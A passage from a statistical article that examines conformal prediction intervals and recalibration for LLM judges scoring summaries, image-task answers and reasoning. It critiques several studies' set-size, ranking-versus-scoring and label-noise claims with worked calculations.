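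The comparison between the teams is only suggestive because their methods differ in more than recalibration. Gupta and Kumar asked for a single whole number with no explanation, on a scale from "very poor" to "excellent". Sheng and colleagues used G-Eval, a set of longer prompts with evaluation steps for each criterion. Gupta and Kumar also calibrated on 120 summaries at a time, compared with 800 for Sheng and colleagues.

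The labels also differ, because Gupta and Kumar rounded the average of the three ratings to a whole number (4.67 became 5) and Sheng and colleagues did not. Rounding forces q to be a whole number, which helps explain why Gupta and Kumar's prediction sets for fluency covered 96.7% of labels and were just as large when the target coverage was only 80%.

Comparing results only within Sheng and colleagues' study gives better control, because the judge, prompt, summaries and labels stay the same. Qwen's raw fluency scores had a mean absolute error of 1.958. Errors on this scale can't exceed 4 points, so if 90% of them are at most q, the mean absolute error is at most 0.9q + 0.4. This means q must be at least 1.73, and since the errors come in thirds of a point, it must be at least 2. An interval around the raw score would therefore be at least 4 points wide before trimming, compared with 0.95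 for R2CCP.

The same figures limit how much of the error a constant offset can explain. The mean signed error cannot be larger in size than the mean absolute error, so the offset is at most 1.958 points. Its square, 3.83, is about 86% of the mean squared error of 4.476. The offset's true share of the squared error is probably close to this limit. Gupta and Kumar describe the summaries as uniformly fluent, so most labels should be near 5, and a score about two points away from such a label must be too low. When nearly all errors have the same sign, the mean signed error is almost as large in size as the mean absolute error.

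Even the best constant correction would leave a mean squared error of at least 0.64. The midpoints of the R2CCP intervals had a mean squared error of 0.41, so the fitted function must also have removed some structured error. It did little to improve the ranking of the summaries, since the rank correlation with human labels was 0.31 for the raw scores and 0.34 for the midpoints.

The log-probabilities alone do not remove the bias. G-Eval can average the five possible scores, weighting each by its probability, but this lowered Qwen's squared error on fluency only from 4.48 to 4.24. Ordinal APS, another tested method, builds a set of scores, starting from the judge's most probable score and extending the set until the probabilities of the scores in it add up to a threshold. For fluency, its sets were 3.05 points wide and still contained only 45% of labels, probably because the judge gave the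 correct labels almost no probability, so the sets could reach the threshold without them. R2CCP used the same judge output but also fitted it to human labels.

### The scale of the fluency prompt

Part of the raw error may come from the judge and the human raters using different scales. Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts* describes G-Eval's prompts as scoring fluency from 1 to 3 and every other criterion from 1 to 5. A summary with flawless fluency therefore gets a 3 from the judge, two points below a human label of 5, even though the judge and the human raters agree.

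Sheng and colleagues slightly changed the G-Eval prompts and printed the one for relevance but not the one for fluency, so it is unclear which scale they used for fluency. They describe their method as mainly for scores from 1 to 5. The size of the error is not enough to identify the scale either, because Qwen's coherence scores on DialSumm, a collection of dialogue summaries, had a mean absolute error of 1.78 even though G-Eval's coherence prompt uses all five points.

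Recalibration can correct a harsh judge and a mismatched scale equally well, so the interval width of 0.95 points does not depend on which one caused the error. But if the prompt did use a three-point scale, the raw scores were not directly comparable with the labels, and the raw error is poor evidence that Qwen judges fluency harshly.

### Offsets from the prompt

Prompt wording can also shift a judge's scores, and recalibration can remove much of that shift. Sheng and colleagues tested this on GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of AI-generated images, with a vision-language model from the Qwen family. One prompt asked only for a score, and the other set out a longer chain of checks. The raw scores had a mean squared error of 1.18 with the longer prompt and 0.90 with the shorter one. After recalibration, the squared errors of the interval midpoints were 0.77 and 0.74, and the intervals were 2.45 and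 2.43 points wide. Most of the error added by the longer prompt was therefore systematic.

They also reworded the SummEval prompts in five ways for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. After recalibration, the intervals for coherence were all between 2.97 and 3.03 points wide, so the wording had little effect on them. The reason is unclear because they do not report the raw errors for each version. The rewordings may have shifted the scores by amounts that recalibration removed, or hardly shifted them at all.

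### Recalibrated judges and raw human raters

Sheng and colleagues also compared the judges with people. They picked one of each summary's three human ratings at random and built a symmetric interval around it to predict the average of all three. For fluency, the human interval was 1.33 points wide and covered 96.3% of labels. In the same split of the data, Qwen's recalibrated interval was 0.81 points wide and covered 88.0%.

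The paper concludes that R2CCP consistently matches or beats the human baseline, but the comparison favours the judge. It uses recalibrated judge output but raw human ratings, so a rater's habitual harshness or leniency could still widen the human intervals. The judge's intervals also covered fewer labels, which explains part of the difference in width. For coherence, the human intervals were narrower than those of all three judges, at 2.00 points against 2.17 to 2.65, and they also covered more labels.

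### Set size and document difficulty

Gupta and Kumar treat the size of a prediction set as a sign of how hard a document is to judge. They recommend accepting a judge's score if the set contains at most two labels and considering human review if it contains all five. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.576 between set size and the judge's absolute error, over 1,918 observations from four judges and four criteria. The sets for different judges also tended to be large on the same documents.

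With a single q for each judge and criterion, however, only trimming at the ends of the scale makes set sizes differ. For a score s, the set contains min(5, s + q) − max(1, s − q) + 1 labels:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| q = 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| q = 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| q = 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An easy summary and a hard one with the same score get the same set of labels. When q = 2, the recommended rule would send every score of 3 to a human. It would also never accept a score outright, because even the smallest set has three labels.

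Qwen's fluency sets average 4.76 labels, which the table shows is impossible with q = 1 or q = 4, so q must have been 2 or 3. If it was 2, Qwen gave a score of 3 to at least 76% of the summaries. The sets would then be large because Qwen gave nearly every summary the same middling score, while people mostly gave high ones.

The pooled correlation of 0.576 combines judges and criteria with different values of q. Because q is larger where errors are larger, pooling would produce a positive correlation even if set size gave no information about individual summaries. Within a single criterion, Gupta and Kumar found correlations of 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. These figures still combine four judges, each with its own q.

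The single-judge correlations cover only coherence and consistency. Seven of the eight values lie between −0.03 and 0.25, and the other is 0.65, for Qwen on consistency. If most labels are 5, a correlation can be high even when set size does not reflect difficulty. The error is then usually 5 minus the score, so a score of 3 has a larger error than a score of 5, and it also has a larger set. A user could still benefit from checking the 3s, but could find them from the scores alone.

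Judges similarly agree with each other because two judges that both give a summary a middling score will both give it a large set. The highest correlation, 0.81, was between GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small on fluency. Both judges had an average set size of 4.99, so only about one summary in a hundred got fewer than five labels. The correlation therefore depends on a few summaries at most.

Recalibrated intervals can reflect how certain the judge was about each answer. In R2CCP, the density curve depends on all five log-probabilities, so two answers with the same score can get intervals of different widths.

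### Interval midpoints as corrected scores

Sheng and colleagues propose using the midpoint of the interval as a corrected score. On both summary datasets, SummEval and DialSumm, the midpoints had lower mean squared error and mean absolute error than the raw scores for all three judges and all four criteria. Qwen's squared error for coherence on DialSumm, for example, fell from 3.93 to 0.24.

The paper describes its results on reasoning tasks as similar, but its figures are mixed. It tested three judges, each with two prompting methods, on four small sets of written reasoning with about 200 answers each. The midpoints had a lower squared error than the raw scores in 13 of the 24 combinations, and a lower absolute error in only 6. With SocREval, a prompt that asks the judge to write its own answer before grading, Qwen's midpoints were worse than its raw scores on all four sets by both measures.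 On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, using the midpoints raised Qwen's mean absolute error from 0.65 to 1.06.

One likely reason is that these judges had less bias to remove. Qwen's raw squared error with SocREval was between 0.59 and 1.74 on the four sets, far below its 4.48 for fluency. A network trained on at most 100 labels also adds errors. The midpoint is also a poor estimate when the interval is wide. An interval from 1 to 5 has a midpoint of 3 even if people gave nearly all such answers a 1 or a 5. The mean or median of the fitted distribution would use more of what the network has learned. Sheng and colleagues call the midpoint a convenient heuristic.

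The intervals on the reasoning sets also fell short of their 90% target. With SocREval prompts, R2CCP's average coverage was between 84% and 88% in all twelve combinations of judge and data set. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the samples were too small for good calibration, but a small calibration set should not push the average over 30 random splits below 90% if the function is fitted and the threshold set on separate items. This consistent shortfall suggests that some items were used for both, or that the threshold lacked the small-sample correction. The paper does not explain how the calibration half was divided between fitting the function and setting the threshold.

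Sheng and colleagues also tried to get a judge to correct itself. They showed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, its earlier score and the prediction interval, and asked it to grade again. The squared error barely changed on any of the four reasoning sets. On CosmosQA, for example, it went from 2.20 to 2.19. In some cases the judge kept a score of 4 even though the interval ran from 4.67 to 5. When scores between whole numbers were allowed, the judge often moved its score to the nearest end of the interval. A fitted function corrects every score without relying on the judge to revise it.

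### Using a correction on different data

A fitted correction is only reliable for answers like those in the fitting data. Sheng and colleagues calibrated R2CCP on SummEval and applied it to DialSumm, which has the same four criteria. Qwen's intervals for consistency then covered only 20% of labels. When they calibrated on DialSumm and applied R2CCP to SummEval, the fluency intervals covered 27%.

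Rounding the ends of the intervals to the nearest possible label raised coverage for fluency from 27% to 90%, while the average width grew only from 1.16 to 1.22 points. Most of the missed fluency labels must therefore have been just outside the intervals, such as a label of 5 when the interval ends at 4.9. For consistency labels, from SummEval to DialSumm, the same rounding raised coverage only to 31%, so most of those labels were well outside the intervals.

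## Systematic errors that no correction removes

A correction has to make the same prediction for every answer that gets the same output from the judge. If a judge gives a 4 to both excellent and poor answers, no function of that 4 can separate them, so the interval for a 4 has to include the labels of both. The judge's output has lost information about quality, so the intervals stay wide however well the correction fits.

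### The spread that remains after a linear correction

The correlation between scores and labels, ρ, determines how much a straight-line correction can achieve. The least-squares line has slope ρ × SD(label)/SD(score), where SD is the standard deviation, so its predictions have a standard deviation of |ρ| × SD(label). The errors of a least-squares line are uncorrelated with its predictions, so the variance of the labels is the variance of the predictions plus the variance of the errors. It follows that

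remaining spread = SD(label) × √(1 − ρ²).

The formula omits the judge's mean error and the scale it uses because the line has already corrected for both. If the remaining errors are normal, a 90% interval is 3.29 times as wide as their standard deviation.

| Correlation ρ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread that remains | 100% | 97% | 92% | 80% | 66% | 44% |

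At a correlation of 0.40, the judge removes only 8% of the spread. Removing half would require a correlation of 0.87, and many judges are far below that. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports correlations between 0.40 and 0.75 for seven judges on the four SummEval criteria, and as low as 0.25 for how understandable a text is.

A curved correction function can fit better than a straight line, but it cannot restore information missing from the judge's output. Under the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, processing a signal never adds information about its source. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, proved an approximate version for conformal prediction. They measure an input's value by how much it shrinks the average prediction set, and show that a degraded copy cannot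 shrink the set more than the original, apart from error terms for an imperfect model and a finite calibration set. Their proofs cover classification with two common nonconformity scores. When they blurred images or added noise to the data, the degraded inputs sometimes seemed more useful than the originals if the calibration set was small, but this effect faded as the calibration set grew.

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) links the size of prediction sets to the uncertainty that remains about the label once the model's output is known. When that uncertainty is high, the sets cannot be both small and reliable.

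### Three judges of image tasks

Kumar and colleagues give the most detailed public data on this problem. They had three judges score 5,717 answers from 14 visual tasks, such as reading charts, describing photographs and assessing the look of images. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had collected the answers from AI models for *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, and six of the paper's authors had labelled them.

Each judge wrote an analysis and then gave a score from 1 to 5. Kumar and colleagues randomly split the answers into calibration and test halves ten times and aimed for 90% coverage. The interval widths below come from R2CCP, which fits a label distribution to the judge's log-probabilities.

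| | Phi-4 | LLaVA-Critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with labels | 0.303 | 0.402 | 0.459 |
| Mean error, all answers | +0.08 | +0.38 | −0.05 |
| Mean error at label 1 (641 answers) | +1.98 | +1.73 | +0.89 |
| Mean error at label 2 (707) | +1.13 | +1.21 | +0.43 |
| Mean error at label 3 (1,263) | +0.34 | +0.79 | +0.23 |
| Mean error at label 4 (1,791) | −0.35 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
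| Mean error at label 5 (1,314) | −1.04 | −0.74 | −0.87 |
| Average size of the five, weighted by count | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Interval width | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.85 |

Phi-4 scores too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top, and these large errors nearly cancel in its overall mean. As the human label rises from 1 to 5, Phi-4's average score rises only from 2.98 to 3.96, while Gemini's rises from 1.89 to 4.13.

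Ranking the judges by the average size of their errors by label, or by the correlation, gives the same order as ranking them by interval width. Ranking them by overall mean error does not, since LLaVA-Critic has the largest mean error but only the second-widest intervals. This is weak evidence, because three judges can be ordered in only six ways and an unrelated measure would match the order of the widths one time in six.

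Other studies also find judges that overscore weak work and underscore strong work. Sunkavalli found that, on the 1000-point scale, the twelve essay judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. Sunkavalli treats these figures as upper bounds because noise in the human scores exaggerates the pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 levels for each level of the human label. The same calculation between two human raters gave 0.50, so people show some of this compression too. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier reports that language models avoid the ends of the scale.

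Small mean errors also hide large individual errors in newer models. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.3 had the smallest mean error of the judges that were too lenient, at +2.01%. Yet its scores differed from the human experts' by an average of 13.03 percentage points, the most of any judge. The paper describes this grading as erratic rather than systematic, but systematic errors that cancel out could produce the same two figures.

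### What a 4 from Phi-4 reveals

The errors by label show how the judge scored items with each human label. A user has only the judge's score and needs to know which human labels are likely given that score. The published cross-tabulation and the label counts are enough to calculate this.

Phi-4 gave a score of 4 to about 2,800 answers, or 49% of the total. Of these, about 215 were labeled 1 (33.6% of the 641 answers with that label), 268 were labeled 2, 562 labeled 3, 1,007 labeled 4 and 748 labeled 5.

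| Human label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 11% | 12% | 22% | 31% | 23% |
| Answers that Phi-4 scored 4 | 8% | 10% | 20% | 36% | 27% |

The two distributions are close, so a score of 4 from Phi-4 is weak evidence about the answer. Labels 3 to 5 cover 83% of the answers scored 4. A 90% set must also include label 2, which raises the coverage to 92% and the width to 3 points.

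Without the judge, the prediction set would need all five labels to reach the 90% target, because labels 2 to 5 cover only 88.8% of all answers. The judge's score removes one label from the set only because the target happens to lie between 88.8% and 92%. At a target of 88% or 95%, the set would be the same size with or without the judge.

A 5 from Phi-4 is hardly more informative than a 4. The average label is 3.80 for answers scored 5 and 3.64 for answers scored 4. About 11% of the answers scored 5 have a label of 1, a larger share than among the answers scored 4.

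### The removable part of the error

The same tables show how much a correction could improve each judge's scores. Among corrections that use only the score, the one with the smallest mean squared error replaces each score with the average label of the answers that received it. Without a judge, the best prediction for every answer is the overall average label, 3.43.

| Mean squared error | No judge | Phi-4 | LLaVA-Critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
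|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | – | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.36 |
| Best correction of the score | 1.62 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.27 |

All three judges' raw scores are worse predictions than 3.43 for every answer. After correction they are all better, though not by much.

Gemini has the largest error before correction and the smallest after it. It gives many 1s and 5s, which produce large errors when they are wrong, but a correction can move those scores towards the middle. This removes 46% of its squared error. Phi-4 already gives mostly scores near the middle, and a correction removes only 25% of its squared error. The remaining error arises because answers with the same score have different labels, partly because of label noise.

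The square roots of the corrected errors are 1.21, 1.17 and 1.13 points, compared with 1.27 without a judge. These reductions of 5%, 8% and 11% match those the linear formula gives for correlations of 0.303, 0.402 and 0.459, so a more flexible function of the score brings practically no improvement here.

### Interval width without a judge

Intervals can reach 90% coverage on this benchmark without any judge. Giving every answer the range 2 to 5 covers 88.8% of labels. Widening that range to 1 to 5 for a randomly chosen 11% of answers raises coverage to 90%, with an average width of 3.11 points.

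Comparing the reported widths of 3.13, 3.05 and 2.85 with 3.11 understates how useful the judges are, because the R2CCP intervals can end between labels. An interval from 1.4 to 5 contains the same whole-number labels as one from 2 to 5 but is 0.6 points wider.

A fairer comparison uses the shortest intervals that end on labels. These can be calculated from the cross-tabulations:

1. Start with the range 1 to 5 for every judge score.
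2. For each score, find the share of its answers that have the label at either end of the range.
3. Drop the end label with the smallest share.
4. Repeat until the dropped labels account for 10% of all answers, dropping the last one for only a random part of the answers if necessary.

Kumar and colleagues also widened intervals to the nearest labels, which raised coverage to about 98%. Those intervals can be compared with the shortest possible ones at the same coverage.

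| Average width | No judge | Phi-4 | LLaVA-Critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible, 90% coverage | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.57 | 2.42 |
| Shortest possible, 98% coverage | 3.83 | 3.75 | 3.60 | 3.43 |
| Reported by Kumar and colleagues, 98% coverage | – | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.41 |

At 98% coverage, the reported intervals are almost exactly as narrow as the scores allow, so a better fit to the scores could not have made them noticeably narrower. R2CCP also received the log-probabilities of all five scores, but these added very little information beyond the score itself.

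The judges help, but how much depends on the coverage target. At 90% the best intervals are 9%, 17% and 22% narrower than without a judge, while at 98% they are only 2%, 6% and 10% narrower. Zhang and Bates give a similar example with artificial data, in which two inputs had nearly the same total information, but one shrank the sets more at high coverage and the other at low coverage.

### Why these intervals are wide

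Kumar and colleagues attribute the interval widths to the structured errors in their by-label table, and say that large, inconsistent deviations increase the nonconformity scores. That would be true of intervals built around raw scores, but theirs are built around fitted predictions, and the fitting has already removed any error that depends only on the judge's output.

Phi-4's prediction intervals are wide because its scores for good and bad answers overlap. Average errors for each label need not widen the intervals. A judge could give every answer Phi-4's average score for its label, which is 2.98 for label 1, 3.13 for label 2, and so on up to 3.96. It would have the same average error for each label as Phi-4, but each score would correspond to only one label, so a correction could recover every label and the intervals would have zero width.

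A judge with no information also has large errors by label. If it gave every answer 3.43, its overall mean error would be zero, but its mean error would be +2.43 at label 1 and −1.57 at label 5. The average size of its errors by label would be 1.08, compared with 0.79 for Phi-4 and 0.45 for Gemini. Errors by label therefore partly measure how weakly the scores follow the labels, which may be why they rank the three judges in the same order as the interval widths do.

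Gemini's results also show that a judge's stated confidence matters less than whether its output varies with answer quality. Gemini put more than 99% of its probability on a single score for 83% of the answers, and 68% of its scores were wrong, yet it had the narrowest prediction intervals.

Some of the width comes from the fitting rather than from lost information. Kumar and colleagues fed the log-probabilities of all three judges into R2CCP and got intervals of 3.14 points, wider than the 2.85 for Gemini alone. The combined input contains everything in Gemini's output, so an ideal fit could not have done worse. The extra 0.29 points therefore came from the fitting. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the weaker judges added noise and that there was too little calibration data for the larger input.

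Information from outside the judge's output, such as the task, can also narrow the intervals by separating some answers that the output does not. With R2CCP fitted to each task separately, LLaVA-Critic's intervals averaged 2.84 points over the 14 tasks, compared with 3.05 when it was fitted to all the answers together.

### Ranking and scoring

Kumar and colleagues claim in their title that these judges can rank but cannot score. Their main example compares LLaVA-Critic's results on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, with those on WIT, a collection of Wikipedia images with text in many languages. The correlation was higher on ChartQA (0.507 against 0.164), but the intervals were also wider (3.08 points against 2.38). They conclude that the judge orders chart answers correctly but cannot give them reliable absolute scores.

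Even with a correlation of 0.507, the judge often orders answers differently from the human. If scores and labels were jointly normal with correlation ρ, the judge would order two random answers as the human does with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This would be 67% for ChartQA and 55% for WIT, compared with 50% for guessing.

One proposed explanation for the gap between ranking and scoring is that ranking needs only a consistent order, while scoring also needs the right magnitudes. But R2CCP learns the magnitudes from human labels. If a judge always gave higher scores to answers with higher labels, a monotone correction would recover the labels and the intervals would be very narrow.

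To measure the mismatch, they subtract the share of the scale that the interval leaves out from the correlation:

gap = |ρ| − (1 − width/4).

They read the ChartQA gap of 0.507 − 0.23 = +0.28 as strong ranking with weak scoring. This assumes that a correlation of 0.5 should produce an interval half as wide as the scale. Under the residual-spread formula, that correlation narrows the interval by only 13%, relative to the no-judge width rather than the full scale. If the no-judge interval is 3.6 points wide, a perfectly corrected judge with a correlation of 0.5 has an interval of about 3.1 points and also has a gap of +0.28.

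The no-judge width depends on how much the labels vary, which can differ between tasks. If the labels were equally spread on both tasks, the formula would make the ChartQA intervals 13% narrower than the WIT ones. They were 29% wider, so the ChartQA labels would have to be about 1.5 times as spread out as the WIT labels to explain the difference.

Kumar and colleagues give label counts only for the whole benchmark, but LLaVA-Critic's error sizes on each task allow a rough estimate of how much that task's labels vary. If the model's scores vary as much as the labels do, the labels have a standard deviation of about 0.9 on WIT and 1.4 on ChartQA. A difference of that size would explain the wider intervals.

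The other judges provide another check. Dividing each judge's reported interval width by √(1 − ρ²) estimates the width without a judge. If the labels determine that width, the estimates for one task should agree across judges.

| | ChartQA correlation | ChartQA width | Implied no-judge width | WIT correlation | WIT width | Implied no-judge width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 0.507 | 3.08 | 3.57 | 0.164 | 2.38 | 2.41 |
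| Phi-4 | 0.261 | 3.52 | 3.65 | 0.400 | 2.48 | 2.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.494 | 2.83 | 3.25 | 0.294 | 2.39 | 2.50 |

The estimates are 3.3 to 3.7 points for ChartQA and 2.4 to 2.7 for WIT, even though the judges' correlations vary widely. Phi-4 does not show the supposed mismatch, since its correlation is higher and its intervals are narrower on WIT than on ChartQA. In the original benchmark study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4V had similar correlations on the two tasks, 0.645 and 0.579.

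Label spread may also help explain why the order of the 14 tasks by interval width is so similar for different judges. The rank correlation is 0.93 between LLaVA-Critic and Phi-4 and 0.82 between LLaVA-Critic and Gemini. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the task matters more than the judge, and all judges of a task share the same labels. The judges also share the noise in those labels, which adds to the label spread, so these correlations cannot separate the effects of spread and noise.

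A wider range of labels can raise the correlation and widen the intervals at the same time. Suppose a judge's score is the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 on each of two tasks. If the labels on the first task have a standard deviation of 0.9, the correlation between score and label is 0.60, and the labels still have a standard deviation of 0.72 once the score is known. If the labels on the second task have a standard deviation of 1.4, these figures rise to 0.76 and 0.91. The judge therefore appears to rank better but score less accurately on the second task, even though its noise is the same.

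*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* makes the same point about reliability statistics, which depend partly on how much the scored samples differ in quality. *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems* (2024) also warns against carelessly comparing correlations across datasets.

Ranking systems by their average scores can still be easier than scoring individual answers, because averaging over many answers reduces the noise. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026), a judge put three AI models in the same order as the human raters did, although its averages were typically 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than theirs. That result is only weak evidence of how well the judge scores a single answer.

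The other is to ask the judge to compare two answers directly. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4V chose the same answer as people in 77.3% of pairs, leaving out ties. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.49 with the labels, so under the normal assumption they would order about 66% of random pairs correctly. Leaving out ties may explain part of the difference, because it removes the hardest pairs. But a direct comparison is also a new query, so it can supply information that the separate scores lack. Kumar and colleagues recommend such comparisons when intervals are wide.

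### Reporting width relative to no judge

A prediction interval 3 points wide can come from a poor judge or from labels that vary a lot. To help separate these cases, an evaluator can also report the width without the judge, found by running the same conformal method on the same calibration set with a constant in place of the judge's output. This requires no extra labels. If the ratio of the judge's width to this baseline is near 1, the judge barely narrows the interval at that coverage target.

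With the implied no-judge widths, LLaVA-Critic's ratio is 0.86 on ChartQA and 0.99 on WIT. These ratios are illustrative because they are derived from the correlations, and the actual labels could give different values. By this measure, the judge helps more on ChartQA, even though its intervals are wider there.

Interval width as a share of the scale is a poor substitute for this ratio. In their abstract, Kumar and colleagues describe intervals covering about 40% to 70% of the score range, but those figures come from dividing the widths by 5. A scale from 1 to 5 spans only 4 points, so the correct shares are 52% to 88%, as given in their main text. Even the correct shares don't show how much of the range the intervals would have had to cover anyway because of the labels.

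The baseline also matters for reading narrow intervals, which may owe little to the judge. With Qwen as the judge, Sheng and colleagues found an interval of 0.95 points for fluency. Qwen's raw scores had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the labels, and an ordinary correlation of that size would remove about 5% of the spread. Because the summaries differ little in fluency, an interval based on the labels alone would probably have been almost as narrow. Gupta and Kumar's much larger raw-score sets may well have been wider than sets made without a judge.

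When more than 90% of the labels are identical, the no-judge width is zero, so the ratio has no meaning. The evaluator can report the two widths side by side instead.

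## How noisy human labels imitate judge bias

A human label reflects both the answer's true quality and the rater's own error. If a table shows a judge's average error at each label as though the label were the true quality, even a faultless judge will look biased.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose that true quality is 2, 3 or 4 with equal chance, and that the human label differs from it by −1, 0 or +1, also with equal chance. The judge reports the true quality exactly. The nine combinations of quality and rater error are equally likely, and they sort by label as follows:

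| Human label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True qualities with this label | 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| Judge's average score | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Judge's average error | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Although all the judge's scores are right, it appears to overscore poor answers and underscore good ones. An answer gets a label of 1 only when its quality is 2 and the rater was a point too harsh. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which items selected for an extreme value on a noisy measurement tend to be closer to the average on any other measurement.

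The strength of the effect depends on the reliability of the labels, R, which is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the labels. Here R is (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5. If the relation is linear, a faultless judge's average score rises by R points for each point of the label, and so does the average label from a second, equally noisy rater.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports slopes of 0.29 to 0.44 for the judges and 0.50 for a second human rater. If the labels in both calculations were equally noisy, a perfect judge would also have reached only 0.50. Under that assumption, dividing the judges' slopes by 0.50 gives slopes of 0.58 to 0.88 against true quality, so the judges do compress the scale, but much less than the raw slopes suggest.

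Label noise also lowers the agreement a good judge can reach. In the example, the faultless judge's correlation with the labels is √0.5, or 0.71, while two raters correlate at only 0.50. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) tested this with simulated essays scored from 0 to 10, comparing an ideal scorer with two raters at five levels of noise. The ideal scorer's agreement with the noisy scores closely matched the theoretical ceiling. Agreement between the two raters is lower than that ceiling, so a judge that agrees with a rater better than a second rater does is not necessarily overfitting to the rater's habits.

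### Error by label and label by score

A user can take the answers that people labeled 1 and measure how far the judge's scores are from that label on average, or take the answers that the judge scored 1 and measure their average label. In the example above, the judge has errors of up to a point by the first measure and none by the second, because the answers it scores 2, 3 and 4 have average labels of exactly 2, 3 and 4.

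An interval built from the judge's score depends on the second question because the user knows only the score, as with Phi-4's scores of 4. Estimates of averages depend on it too. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) considers a large set of answers with only judge scores and a small set that also has human labels. The optimal estimate of the overall average label uses the average label at each judge score.

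For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the answers to the two questions have opposite signs. The last two rows below combine Kumar and colleagues' published cross-tabulation with their label counts.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error where the human label is … | +0.89 | +0.43 | +0.23 | −0.15 | −0.87 |
| Average human label where Gemini's score is … | 2.43 | 3.15 | 3.37 | 3.57 | 4.00 |
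| Average error where Gemini's score is … | −1.43 | −1.15 | −0.37 | +0.43 | +1.00 |

On answers that people labelled 1, Gemini's scores were too high by 0.89 on average. On answers that Gemini scored 1, its scores were too low by 1.43 on average, because only a third of those answers had a label of 1. At either end of the scale, errors can go in only one direction. Since neither scores nor labels go below 1, any error on an answer labelled 1 must be an overscore, and any error on an answer scored 1 must be an underscore.

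Using only the first row to correct Gemini's scores would increase the error, though that row can make Gemini look too generous to poor answers. Subtracting 0.89 from every 1, 0.43 from every 2, and so on along the row would raise the mean squared error from 2.36 to about 4.3, if values outside the scale are allowed. Replacing each score with its average label would lower the error.

The errors by score do not prove bias either. If a judge's scores are noisy, an unusually low score is partly due to chance, and the labels of those answers are closer to the average than the scores are. The cause does not matter for setting an interval, since the average label at a score of 1 is 2.43 either way.

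### How label noise widens the interval

In the example, the faultless judge's errors are equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1, so label noise alone makes the 90% interval 2 points wide. Neither a better judge nor recalibration could narrow it.

If the judge's error and the rater's error are independent and normal, their variances add. The widths below assume that a single rater's noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 points and that the target coverage is 90%.

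| What the interval should contain | Judge error with SD 0.5 | Faultless judge |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.64 | 0 |
| Average of three raters | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| One rater's label | 3.10 | 2.63 |

Removing all of the judge's error narrows the prediction interval for a single rater's label by only 0.47 points. An evaluator could easily blame the judge for width that comes mostly from noise in the labels.

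Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025) measured the widening in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*. They trained a neural network to estimate people's ages from X-rays, then added random noise to the ages in the calibration set, with a standard deviation one fifth that of the ages. In units of the ages' standard deviation, the average interval width grew from 0.58 to 0.95 for chest X-rays and from 0.66 to 0.94 for hand X-rays. Adding the variances gives predicted widths of 0.88 and 0.93, close to the measured values. The wider intervals contained the true age in 96% and 94% of cases, instead of the intended 90%.

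Noise that spreads the labels out typically produces this extra coverage. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on one annotator's labels, which differed from the majority vote of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. The prediction sets were larger than with clean labels and contained the majority label about 93% of the time. They found the same pattern when predicting the aesthetic quality of photographs, where they calibrated on the average of 10 ratings and treated the average of about 200 as the truth.

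Einbinder and colleagues conclude that users usually don't need to correct for label noise, because the intervals remain valid. Valid intervals can still be too wide, however. The formal guarantee also applies only to labels as noisy as those in the calibration set, as *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) points out, although larger sets will often cover the true label as well.

### The Polaris comparison

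Kumar and colleagues argue that label quality has a large effect on the width of judges' prediction intervals. They tested LLaVA-Critic on the 14-task benchmark, which has one annotator per answer, and on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with scores averaged over at least three annotators and then rounded to the 1 to 5 scale. With the same conformal method, R2CCP, the intervals averaged 3.05 points wide on the 14 tasks and 0.68 on Polaris, with about 90% coverage on both.

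LLaVA-Critic's correlation with the labels was 0.906 on Polaris and 0.402 on the 14 tasks. This comparison cannot separate the effect of label quality from that of task difficulty. Polaris has cleaner labels, but it also has a single, well-defined task and a simpler prompt that covers only how well the caption fits the image.

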